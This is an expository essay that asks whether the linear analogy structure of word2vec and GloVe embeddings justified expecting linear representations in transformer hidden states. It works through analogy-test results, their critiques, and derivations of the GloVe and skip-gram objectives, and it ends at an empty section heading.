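# Did linear structure in word2vec and GloVe justify expecting it in transformers?

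## Word vectors, transformers and the inference from one to the other

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a program assigns to a word so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The numbers serve as coordinates, which makes each list a vector. Two methods, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), made embeddings popular, partly because relations between words appeared as differences between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" often gives a result near "queen". Some years later, researchers who study the inside of large language models came to expect that concepts such as gender, or being in French, would similarly correspond to directions in the internal vectors of transformers, the much deeper networks on which those models run. This expectation is called the linear representation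 hypothesis, and word vectors are its usual precedent. How good a precedent they are depends on why word vectors are linear and whether the same reason applies in transformers.

### Word embeddings

Word2vec and GloVe both learn from which words appear near each other. Let P(i) be the probability of word i in a body of text, and P(i, j) the probability that i and j appear together within a window of a few words. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair is the logarithm of P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)). It is zero if the two words appear together as often as they would if they were independent, and log 8 if they appear together eight times as often as that.

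The model that learns from these statistics is little more than two tables of vectors, one for words and one for context words, and a dot product between a vector from each (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). In a log-bilinear model, the log-probability of a pair equals this dot product, apart from added terms. The model does nothing else to the vectors before taking the dot product, so any regularity it learns from the text must show up in the vectors.

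The difference between two word vectors is a vector offset, and it stands for the relation between the words. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe a property of text that would make the offsets king − queen and man − woman agree. For every context word x,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman).

The equal-ratio condition holds if, for every context word, the ratio of its probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" equals the same ratio for "man" and "woman". For example, "he" is more likely to appear near "king" than near "queen", by roughly the same factor as for "man" and "woman". "Crown" is common near both "king" and "queen" and rare near both "man" and "woman", so both ratios are close to one. In logarithms, the condition means that king's PMI minus queen's equals man's minus woman's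 for every context word. If the condition held exactly and the embedding preserved the whole PMI matrix, the word vectors would satisfy king − queen = man − woman. However, real text meets the condition only roughly, and embeddings compress the matrix a great deal.

### What a transformer adds

A transformer also starts from a table of vectors. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state.

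Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between words. As Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, learned matrices turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value, and the dot product between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value reaches the first. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Işık illustrates this with the name Michael Jordan in the lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*. Units of the MLP become active when the vector contains "Michael", "Jordan" and the two together, and their combined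 output adds "plays basketball".

The addition is literal. Every attention and MLP step adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the token embedding and ends as the last hidden state. Layer normalisation, usually applied just before each step, rescales the vector to a standard size. At the end the network takes the last hidden state h(x) for a text x and multiplies it with an unembedding u(y), of which there is one for every token y in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides by their total, which gives the probability of each possible next token:

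p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / Z(x), so log p(y | x) = h(x)·u(y) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the total. The last step of a transformer is therefore log-bilinear, and this is the closest resemblance between the two kinds of model. The earlier steps have no counterpart in word2vec or GloVe. The word "bank" has a single word2vec vector, whereas its hidden state varies with the text before it, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Saglam and colleagues measured computes that state through 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per position.

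### Three meanings of "linear representation"

"A concept is a direction" can mean at least three things, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that the offsets within similar word pairs are parallel, so woman − man points the same way as queen − king. The second is that a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on hidden states, predicts the concept correctly. The third is that adding a fixed vector to the hidden state, called steering, changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. The word-vector analogies were evidence of parallel offsets. Park and colleagues remark that it is not clear in advance how the three meanings relate.

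Analogy arithmetic can work even where a linear probe fails. In a toy example, four words lie on a line, with man at 0, woman at 1, king at 5 and queen at 6. The offset from male to female is 1 in both pairs, so king − man + woman equals queen. But no cut-off on the line separates 0 and 5 from 1 and 6, so a linear probe for gender fails.

Suppose the words have two coordinates: man (0, 0), woman (1, 0), king (0, 5), queen (1, 9). The first coordinate gives the gender of every word, so a probe can read gender perfectly. But the offsets from man to woman and from king to queen are (1, 0) and (1, 4), which are far from parallel, and king − man + woman is (1, 5), which is closer to king than to queen. If every later layer of the network also multiplied the first coordinate by zero, adding to it would not change the output, so gender would be readable but not steerable.

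A layer can hold many features as added directions that linear probes cannot recover accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a hidden state as a sum of feature directions, so switching a feature on always adds the same offset. If at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice to recover them with a nonlinear decoder. A linear decoder needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), which grows roughly as k², so a layer can have enough dimensions for a nonlinear decoder but too few for a linear one.

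Probes can also pick up features other than the intended one. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness too, while the offset between matched French and English words would not. Probes can also succeed trivially. Saglam and colleagues tested whether a linear boundary separates hidden states for scientific abstracts by subject. They dropped two subjects with fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because some of the models have more dimensions than that, and a boundary then always exists. On the remaining six subjects, Llama 3.1 8B separated all 15 pairs perfectly in its best layer. The smallest GPT-2 separated none of them perfectly, although the classifier's average accuracy was 96.7%. Whether GPT-2 counts as linearly representing an abstract's subject therefore depends on the accuracy required.

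Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that offsets and probes are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If the scale of one coordinate is doubled, an offset along it doubles, but the probe weight must halve to give the same reading. Evidence for one is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. Steering vectors are the same kind of object as word-vector offsets, so the analogy results are somewhat more relevant to steering than to probing. They still don't establish that steering will work, because it depends on what the network goes on to compute, and an offset between two stored vectors describes only their geometry.

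### The inference

Written out in full, the step from word vectors to transformers needs five premises:

1. In word2vec and GloVe embeddings, many relations between words appear as roughly parallel offsets.
2. Some cause C, in the way these embeddings arise, produces the parallel offsets.
3. C is also present in a transformer, at the layer where one looks for the concept.
4. Nothing else in the transformer, such as its attention and MLP steps, cancels the effect of C.
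5. The effect of C in the transformer is linear in the sense that the researcher needs: parallel offsets, readable by a probe, or changeable by adding a vector.

Conclusion: concepts in the transformer's hidden states are directions, in that sense.

Only the first premise reports an observation about word vectors. The conclusion also doesn't specify how many concepts it covers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) adopt a distinction between a strong version, on which all features are directions, and a weak version, on which some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding form of the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues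 want every claim to specify its model, layer, feature and data, and the third premise needs to specify at least the layer.

Researchers did infer from word vectors to transformers, though they seldom said so explicitly. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) opens by observing that language models often represent concepts linearly, and cites eleven works for this. Three of them are about word vectors, as the paper's literature review later makes clear. Korchinski and colleagues are more explicit. They call linear analogies in word embeddings the "natural precursor" to the linear structure of larger models, and conclude that understanding the simple case matters for understanding linear representations in general. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) presents the linear representation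 hypothesis as a formalisation of the word-vector finding, and *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) illustrates it with king and queen. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) takes a "linear subspace hypothesis" from a 2016 paper on gender bias in word embeddings and restates it for a language model's representation space.

Some of these papers may cite word vectors as history without arguing from them. Lee and colleagues say only that the early regularities "likely contributed" to the idea's prominence. Jiang and colleagues call the evidence mainly empirical and ask whether the linearity could be illusory, so they did not treat word vectors as settling the question. But the pattern of citation is consistent enough to show that researchers treated word vectors as a reason to expect linear structure in transformers, and not merely as an illustration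 of the idea.

### How much a precedent can license

Whether the expectation was justified depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether it turned out to be true. Evidence can justify an expectation to three degrees.

The strongest justification is a mathematical proof that C produces directions under certain conditions and that a transformer meets those conditions at the layer in question.

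Linear structure in word2vec and GloVe could still make linear structure in transformers more probable without establishing it. It does so if we would be more likely to see linear word vectors in a world where transformers have linear structure than in one where they don't. A suspected common cause is enough to expect this. If the two kinds of model shared no relevant cause, linear structure in word vectors would be almost no evidence about transformers.

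The weakest conclusion that word vectors could support is that linear structure in transformers was worth testing for. Even an unlikely hypothesis is worth testing if it is easy to test and would be useful if true. Training a linear classifier takes little compute, and, as Park and colleagues observe, researchers could interpret and control a model with linear algebra if the hypothesis were true.

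Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, with popularising the hypothesis in machine learning. They count 2 new papers using its name in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. By 2022 researchers had the analogy results, several theories to explain them, and evidence that didn't come from word vectors. According to Garg and colleagues, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2016 that linear classifiers extract features such as the presence of a cat or dog more easily from deeper layers of vision networks. Elhage and colleagues also argued from architecture that, because a typical layer first applies a linear function, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction.

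Park and colleagues published their proofs about the output layer in 2023, Jiang and colleagues their theorems in 2024, and Korchinski and colleagues their corpus model in 2025. These works may explain why the expectation came true where it did, but they could not have justified it in 2022 because they did not yet exist.

The inference then depends on what C is. The literature contains five main candidates. The last is the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is the tendency of this usual training method to reach one particular kind of solution among many that fit equally well.

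| Candidate cause | In word2vec and GloVe | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Fits vectors to the company each word keeps | Predicts the next token from all the preceding text |
| Text statistics, such as equal ratios | Present | Present, but the contexts are whole passages |
| Output layer (dot product with a second set of vectors) | Acts directly on the embeddings | Acts directly only on the last hidden state |
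| Residual stream | Absent | Present at every layer |
| Implicit bias of gradient descent | Possible | Possible, with many nonlinear layers in between |

How far the inference holds depends on what causes the linear structure. If gradient descent is responsible, linearity might appear in many kinds of network, and Jiang and colleagues claim that it is not specific to an architecture. If the output layer is responsible, word vectors give reason to expect linearity in the last hidden state but little reason to expect it in the layers below. That would be a problem, because Lee and colleagues find that the proofs so far cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. If the residual stream makes the inner layers linear, the expectation was correct, but word vectors could not have revealed why because they have no residual stream.

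## The analogy test and the models it was run on

The claim that relations between words appear as parallel offsets rests mostly on one test, in which a program completes analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) traces the idea to Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who in 1973 treated concepts as points in a space and solved analogies such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by completing a parallelogram.

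### The vector offset method

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, gave the test its usual form. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?", for example with man, woman and king. The program scales all word vectors to length one and computes

y = b − a + c,

which in the example is woman − man + king. There is rarely a word exactly at y, so the program searches the vocabulary for the word with the highest cosine similarity to y. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

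In practice the program also leaves a, b and c out of the search. The formula in the first paper doesn't mention this, but *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) reports it, and most later studies do the same. That paper counts an answer as correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so a synonym is a mistake.

### The first result came from a recurrent network

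The vectors in the first paper did not come from word2vec. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took them from a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary of it forward in a hidden layer s(t). At each step the network computes

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1)) and p(t) = g(V s(t)),

where p(t) gives the probability of each possible next word. The input w(t) is a list of zeros with a single one at the position of the current word, so U w(t) is simply one column of the matrix U. That column is the word's vector. The function f is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, and g is the softmax. Because the sigmoid stands between the word vector and the output, the model is not log-bilinear in its word vectors.

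The test had 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" Guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right. The best RNN vectors, which had 1,600 dimensions and combined several networks, answered 39.6% correctly. The best vectors from latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts, had 320 dimensions and answered 16.5% correctly. Both methods were trained on the same 320 million words of broadcast news. Vector size explains only part of the gap, since RNN vectors with 320 dimensions still scored 28.5%. LSA compresses its table using only linear algebra, so a linear method is evidently not enough for a high score.

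Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also compared their vectors with older ones published by other researchers, using only the 36,000 words that all the vocabularies shared. On the remaining 6,632 questions, 100-dimensional vectors from Mnih and Hinton's Hierarchical Log-Bilinear Model (HLBL) scored 18.7%, and 80-dimensional RNN vectors scored 19.0%. The log-bilinear model was trained on only 37 million words, about a ninth of the RNN's text. Vectors from Collobert and Weston's network, which has a nonlinear hidden layer, scored 5.0% at best. But that network was trained to rank real text above noise instead of predicting probabilities, so the hidden layer may not explain the low score.

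A second test showed a clearer difference between the RNN vectors and the log-bilinear ones. It measured, for 69 semantic relations, how well each set of vectors ranked word pairs by how typical they were of the relation. The rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.211 for the 80-dimensional RNN vectors and 0.146 for the 100-dimensional log-bilinear ones. The largest RNN vectors reached 0.275, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system.

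Parallel offsets therefore do not require a log-bilinear model. This was useful evidence for expecting linear structure in transformers, because it weakened the obvious objection that word vectors have such structure only because the model that produces them is so simple. Skip-gram, one of the two word2vec models, may still yield offsets for reasons specific to its objective, but that objective cannot be the only cause of offsets.

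### Four architectures on the same text

In the 2013 paper that introduced the word2vec models, Mikolov and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same 320 million words, each with 640-dimensional vectors. One was the recurrent network described above. The second was a feedforward network, which places the vectors of the previous eight words side by side and passes them through a nonlinear hidden layer to predict the next word. The other two were the word2vec models, which have no nonlinear hidden layer. CBOW (continuous bag of words) averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word. Skip-gram takes one word and predicts each of its neighbours. The new test contained 8,869 semantic questions, on topics including capitals, currencies and family terms, and 10,675 syntactic ones.

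| Model | Nonlinear hidden layer | Semantic accuracy (%) | Syntactic accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Yes | 9 | 36 |
| Feedforward network | Yes | 23 | 53 |
| CBOW | No | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | No | 55 | 59 |

The models without a hidden layer did better overall. Mikolov and colleagues found the recurrent network's low score unsurprising, because its word vectors connect directly to the nonlinear layer. In the feedforward network, a learned matrix mixes the coordinates of the word vectors before the nonlinear function applies. A transformer's MLP follows the same order, so the feedforward network's score is perhaps a better guide to transformers than the recurrent network's.

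However, the hidden layer cannot explain the largest difference in the table, skip-gram's 31-point lead over CBOW in semantic accuracy, because neither model has a hidden layer. The feedforward network does have one, but its semantic accuracy is nearly the same as CBOW's. The models also differ in what they predict and which words they predict it from. CBOW uses the words before and after the gap, whereas both neural language models use only the preceding text.

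Training details affect analogy scores about as much as the hidden layer appears to. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reports scores from 47% to 61% for 300-dimensional skip-gram models trained on the same billion words, depending on which faster alternative to the full softmax was used in training. That 14-point spread is larger than the 11 points by which the feedforward network trails CBOW on syntactic questions.

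### Do nonlinear models prefer linear structure?

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues considered the objection that skip-gram vectors suit analogy arithmetic only because skip-gram is linear. They replied that the vectors of sigmoid recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, improve significantly on the task with more training data, which suggested to them that "non-linear models also have a preference for a linear structure" of the word vectors. This is the earliest published argument discussed here that linear structure should extend beyond simple models.

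The cited results do not show that recurrent networks become more accurate with more training data. The earlier paper lists two sets of RNN vectors, with total accuracies of 12.7% and 24.6%, but both were trained on 320 million words. The more accurate set had 640 dimensions, compared with 80 for the other.

The same paper offers better support in its results for the feedforward network. Trained on 320 million words with 640 dimensions, the network scored 23% on semantic questions and 53% on syntactic ones. With six billion words and only 100 dimensions, it scored 34.2% and 64.5%. The comparison is loose because the training texts differed in kind as well as size, but the scores improved even though the vectors were much shorter. A nonlinear network can evidently develop much of this linear structure when it has enough text.

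It is harder to tell whether the model "prefers" linear arrangements, meaning that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards them. Accuracy would also rise with data if the regularity were in the text and more text made it easier to estimate. CBOW's accuracy rose with data too, from 24.0% to 50.4% on questions about common words, as the training text for its 600-dimensional vectors grew from 24 million to 783 million words.

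The recurrent network is also limited as evidence about transformers because Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested its word vectors but not its hidden state, s(t). The word vectors were columns of the input matrix U, which corresponds to a transformer's table of token embeddings, while s(t) corresponds to a transformer's hidden state. Offsets that are equal in U may not remain equal in s(t). Suppose that in one coordinate two related words have the values 0 and 1, and another pair with the same relation has 3 and 4. Both offsets are 1, but after the sigmoid, ignoring the contribution of the earlier text, they are about 0.23 and 0.03. With many coordinates, each shrinking by a different factor, the two offsets can end up pointing in different directions.

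The 2013 results were thus a reason to expect analogies in a deep network's token embeddings, but much weaker evidence about its inner layers. Researchers have since run the same arithmetic on the hidden states of language models, as in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025).

### What a correct answer can hide

Word vectors can pass the analogy test without having parallel offsets. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) trained skip-gram vectors on web text and Wikipedia, then searched the whole vocabulary without excluding the input words. The nearest word to b − a + c was c itself in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. For woman − man + king, the typical answer would be "king".

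A short calculation, close to one by Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, shows why. Let d be the expected answer, and let all vectors have length one. Then d beats c as the nearest word only if

(b − a)·(d − c) > 1 − c·d.

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition requires the angle between them to be less than 60 degrees. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets in word2vec have similar lengths but usually point in directions too different to meet the condition. In each of the 40 relations they examined, the offsets still had a positive cosine similarity on average. So each relation has a common direction, but it accounts for only part of each offset.

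Leaving out the input words makes the test easier to pass for the wrong reason, although it is a sensible rule for solving analogies and Linzen notes that a person would follow it too. If "queen" is the closest neighbour of "king", any small step away from "king" may lead to "queen" once "king" is excluded. Linzen measured this by ignoring a and b and answering with the nearest neighbour of c, which was correct for plurals 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction, to a − b + c, still gave the right plural in 45% of cases.

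Plurals were the extreme case. Over all categories, vectors trained with a window of five words on each side scored 60% with the offset method and about 24% with the nearest neighbour alone, so the offset contributed a good part of the accuracy. A model's total score is still a poor measure of how parallel its offsets are. Linzen's vectors trained with a window of two words had the lowest overall accuracy but the largest gain over the nearest neighbour.

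He also reversed the questions. If offsets were constant, going from state to city should be as easy as going from city to state, since the program only changes the sign. Instead, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%. A state can have several cities, and their offsets to the state can't all be equal unless the cities share a vector. But accuracy also fell for common capitals, from 90% to 53%, even though each country in that category has only one capital.

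Fournier and colleagues identified another reason offsets can look regular. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. To separate this effect from a true capital-of relation, they compared the offsets of correct pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their score is the probability that two correct offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means no difference. Several standard embeddings passed this stricter test on many relations, so the regularities are real, although the original test exaggerates them.

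How much this matters depends on which claim is made about transformers. A direction that separates capitals from countries is enough to support the claim that "being a capital" is a direction, but it does not by itself identify Paris, rather than Beijing, as the capital of France.

### Accuracy across relations

The original semantic questions were also unrepresentative. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) point out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that 56.72% of the questions concern capitals and their countries. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. The relations are divided equally among inflection (student, students), derivation (able, unable), dictionary relations such as synonyms, and facts about the world. The same GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the 2013 questions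 scored 28.5% on BATS.

Accuracy varied widely between relations. In embeddings that Gladkova and colleagues derived from PMI with a three-word window, the offset method was right for 77% of capitals, 71% of regular plurals and 0% of animal shelters (fox, den). It was right for 25% of male and female word pairs, the relation that made the method famous.

A single pair of words is a noisy estimate of a relation. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) used GloVe to find the word that relates to "marry" as "reacquire" does to "acquire", then repeated this with nine other verbs and their "re-" forms. Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The other pairs gave answers such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying". Rogers and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as the target gets further from the starting word.

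Words in a pair usually differ in more than the intended relation. "Queen", for example, is also the name of a band. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies independent component analysis, which splits vectors into statistically independent parts, to the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B, a recent language model. It finds that "king" and "queen" share a "royal" component and that "queen" has a female component. The two words also differ in components for their first letters, so the offset between them is not purely one of gender.

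A failed offset does not mean that the embedding lacks the relation. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, compared the offset from one pair with an average over many pairs and with a method called LRCos. LRCos trains a classifier to recognise the target class, for example words for women, and picks a word that is both likely to belong to it and close to the starting word. The results for skip-gram on BATS were:

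| Type of relation | One offset (%) | Average offset (%) | LRCos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Derivation | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Facts about the world | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

The classifier in LRCos is logistic regression, which is a linear probe. Derived words such as "unable" are therefore much easier to find with a linear probe than with an offset, even in word2vec. Word vectors gave more support than the analogy scores suggest for expecting probes to read concepts in transformers, and less for expecting relations in general to have constant offsets.

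More recently, *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) tested for a wider class of linear relations. It looked for two matrices L and R such that La + Rb is zero when words a and b are related and clearly different from zero when they are not. It used an enlarged BATS with GloVe and two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The error was zero in all three models for inflection and derivation. For facts about the world, it was 0.47 in GloVe and RoBERTa and 0.45 in ModernBERT. For dictionary relations, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, and GloVe did worst.

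The zero errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because two GloVe vectors together have 600 coordinates, while each derivational relation has only 101 to 202 related pairs. With so few pairs, even random vectors would usually allow an exact fit. The higher errors may reflect how the words in each relation are paired more than they reflect the embeddings. If L and R give zero for India and Hindi, India and English, and Britain and English, they must also give zero for Britain and Hindi, whatever the vectors are. The transformers' slightly lower errors are also hard to interpret, because their vectors have more coordinates than GloVe's, which makes them easier to fit.

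## What the GloVe and skip-gram objectives build in

A model's training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises, is the first candidate for the cause of parallel offsets. Korchinski and colleagues still describe the theoretical origin of the analogies as unclear, but the objective's contribution can be derived algebraically, and the GloVe paper gives most of the derivation.

### From ice and steam to the GloVe loss

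Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, asked which properties a model needs to produce linear directions of meaning. They began with the words "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of six billion tokens. Raw co-occurrence probabilities are a poor guide to how the two words differ. Near "ice", the word "water" is about 16 times as common as "solid", but "water" is common near "steam" too. Dividing the probabilities for "ice" by those for "steam" removes what the two words share.

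| Context word x | p(x given ice) / p(x given steam) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| solid | 8.9 | 2.19 |
| gas | 0.085 | −2.47 |
| water | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| fashion | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The ratio is large for "solid", which is related to ice, and small for "gas", which is related to steam. It is near one for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related to neither.

Pennington and colleagues then looked for a function F that computes this ratio from word vectors. Let w(i) be the vector of word i, and c(x) the separate vector that x has as a context word. The most general form is

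F(w(i), w(j), c(x)) = p(x | i) / p(x | j).

A vast number of functions could do this, so "GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" adds requirements until only one is left. It first makes F depend only on the difference w(i) − w(j), on the grounds that vector spaces are inherently linear and subtraction is the most natural way to compare two vectors. The word counts don't require this design choice.

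F now takes two vectors, the difference and c(x), and has to return a single number. A neural network could compute it, but Pennington and colleagues rejected that option because it would "obfuscate the linear structure" they wanted to capture. They used the dot product instead:

F((w(i) − w(j))·c(x)) = p(x | i) / p(x | j).

The next requirement comes from symmetry. If "solid" appears near "ice", then "ice" appears near "solid", so it should be possible to swap the roles of word and context word. As a step towards this, Pennington and colleagues required F to turn subtraction into division, F(a − b) = F(a)/F(b). In mathematical terms, F is a homomorphism from the real numbers under addition to the positive numbers under multiplication. The only continuous functions of this kind are exponentials, e^(sa) for some constant s, and rescaling the vectors makes s equal to 1. Taking logarithms on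 both sides then gives

(w(i) − w(j))·c(x) = log [p(x | i) / p(x | j)].

Let N(i, x) be the number of times x appears near i, and N(i) the number of times any word does. The equation holds if w(i)·c(x) = log p(x | i) = log N(i, x) − log N(i). The last term is the same for every context word, so a learned number b(i), called a bias, can replace it. A second bias b′(x) for the context word restores the symmetry:

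w(i)·c(x) + b(i) + b′(x) = log N(i, x).

This cannot hold for words that never appear together, because zero has no logarithm, and zeros make up 75% to 95% of the table of counts. GloVe therefore minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over all pairs of words:

J = Σ f(N(i, x)) · (w(i)·c(x) + b(i) + b′(x) − log N(i, x))².

The weight f for a pair with count N is (N/100)^(3/4) up to a count of 100 and 1 above that. A pair that never occurs has zero weight, and a pair that occurs once has about 3% of the weight of a pair that occurs 100 times.

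Training thus pushes the vector ice − steam towards a dot product of 2.19 with the context vector of "solid", −2.47 with that of "gas", 0.31 with "water" and −0.04 with "fashion". A single coordinate would be enough. If ice − steam were 1 in that coordinate and 0 in all others, the four context vectors would have these values in it. The learned biases can add the same constant to all four products, which leaves the gap of 4.65 between "solid" and "gas" unchanged.

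Pennington and colleagues also tested how much the logarithm matters. They compressed tables of counts with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation for a given number of dimensions. With 300 dimensions and six billion tokens, vectors from the raw counts answered 7.3% of the analogy questions correctly. Taking the logarithms of the counts (plus one, to avoid log 0) raised this to 60.1%, and GloVe scored 71.7%. Korchinski and colleagues also list the improvement from taking logarithms as an established observation. Most of GloVe's score therefore does not depend on its particular loss, although the weighting seems to matter in larger corpora. On 42 billion tokens, the SVD of log counts, which weights every entry equally, fell to 49.2%, while GloVe rose to 75.0%.

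GloVe's log-ratios are linear by design. Its designers knew the 2013 analogy results and chose the difference and the dot product to suit them, so parallel offsets in GloVe do not independently confirm those in word2vec. They also rejected a neural network because they assumed it could hide linear structure. That is a small argument against extending the expectation to transformers, which have many nonlinear layers between their token embeddings and their output.

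### The skip-gram objective

Skip-gram has the same form, although its designers did not start from ratios. Its training maximises the average log-probability of each word's neighbours. Mikolov and colleagues define the probability of context word x near word i with a softmax,

p(x | i) = exp(w(i)·c(x)) / Z(i),

where Z(i) is the total over the vocabulary. For two words i and j, this gives

log [p(x | i) / p(x | j)] = (w(i) − w(j))·c(x) − log Z(i) + log Z(j).

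The log-ratio is again linear in the difference of the vectors, apart from a constant that does not depend on x. The log Z terms play the same role as the word biases in GloVe. Pennington and colleagues showed that the two losses are closely related. Grouping all occurrences of the same pair turns the skip-gram loss into a weighted sum of cross-entropies, which measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. Replacing the cross-entropies with squared errors between logarithms and adjusting the weights then yields the GloVe loss.

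Mikolov and colleagues used the softmax to explain why adding two word vectors often gives a sensible result. The logarithms of the probabilities are linear in the word vector, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

exp((w(Russian) + w(river))·c(x)) is proportional to p(x | Russian) · p(x | river).

The product is large only for words that are likely to appear near both "Russian" and "river", so adding their vectors works like a logical AND. If "Volga River" tends to appear near those same words, its vector should lie near the sum. In their experiment, "Volga River" was the sum's second-nearest neighbour, after "Moscow".

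By the same reasoning, subtraction corresponds to division. The vector king − man + woman stands for a distribution proportional to

p(x | king) · p(x | woman) / p(x | man).

This explains what the arithmetic does to the probabilities. It does not explain why the result should be the distribution of words around "queen".

### Negative sampling and PMI

Computing Z(i) takes one term for every word in the vocabulary, of which there may be between 100,000 and 10 million. Word2vec usually avoids the sum through negative sampling, which turns prediction into a yes-or-no question. For each real pair (i, x) from the text, the program draws k random words n as fake contexts and trains the vectors to tell the real pair from the fakes. It maximises

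log σ(w(i)·c(x)) + Σ log σ(−w(i)·c(n)),

where the sum runs over the k fakes and σ is the sigmoid. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 fakes for small training sets and 2 to 5 for large ones.

It is not obvious what dot products this produces. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked it out by collecting all the terms that involve one pair of words. Let z = w(i)·c(x), and let D be the total number of pairs in the text. The real pair occurs N(i, x) times, and if the program draws fakes in proportion to their frequency, it produces the same pair as a fake about k·N(i)·N(x)/D times. The pair's contribution to the objective is then

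N(i, x) · log σ(z) + k · (N(i)·N(x)/D) · log σ(−z).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to z is zero, which means that

N(i, x) · σ(−z) = k · (N(i)·N(x)/D) · σ(z).

Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, it follows that e^z = N(i, x)·D / (k·N(i)·N(x)). Without the k, the right-hand side is the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI, so

w(i)·c(x) = PMI(i, x) − log k.

Skip-gram with negative sampling approximates the table of PMI values, shifted down by log k, as a product of two smaller tables of vectors, where k is the number of fake pairs per real pair. With k = 5, two words that appear together eight times as often as chance would get a dot product of log 8 − log 5, or about 0.47. Researchers had used PMI tables in language processing for years before word2vec.

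The shift makes no difference to offsets, because it cancels when we subtract one word vector from another. The same is true of a further detail. Mikolov and colleagues found that fakes work better if the program draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4. This changes the target by an amount that depends only on the context word x, which also cancels. At the optimum,

(w(i) − w(j))·c(x) = PMI(i, x) − PMI(j, x) = log [p(x | i) / p(x | j)],

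just as in the derivation of GloVe, and here without any leftover constant.

### Why the objective does not guarantee parallel offsets

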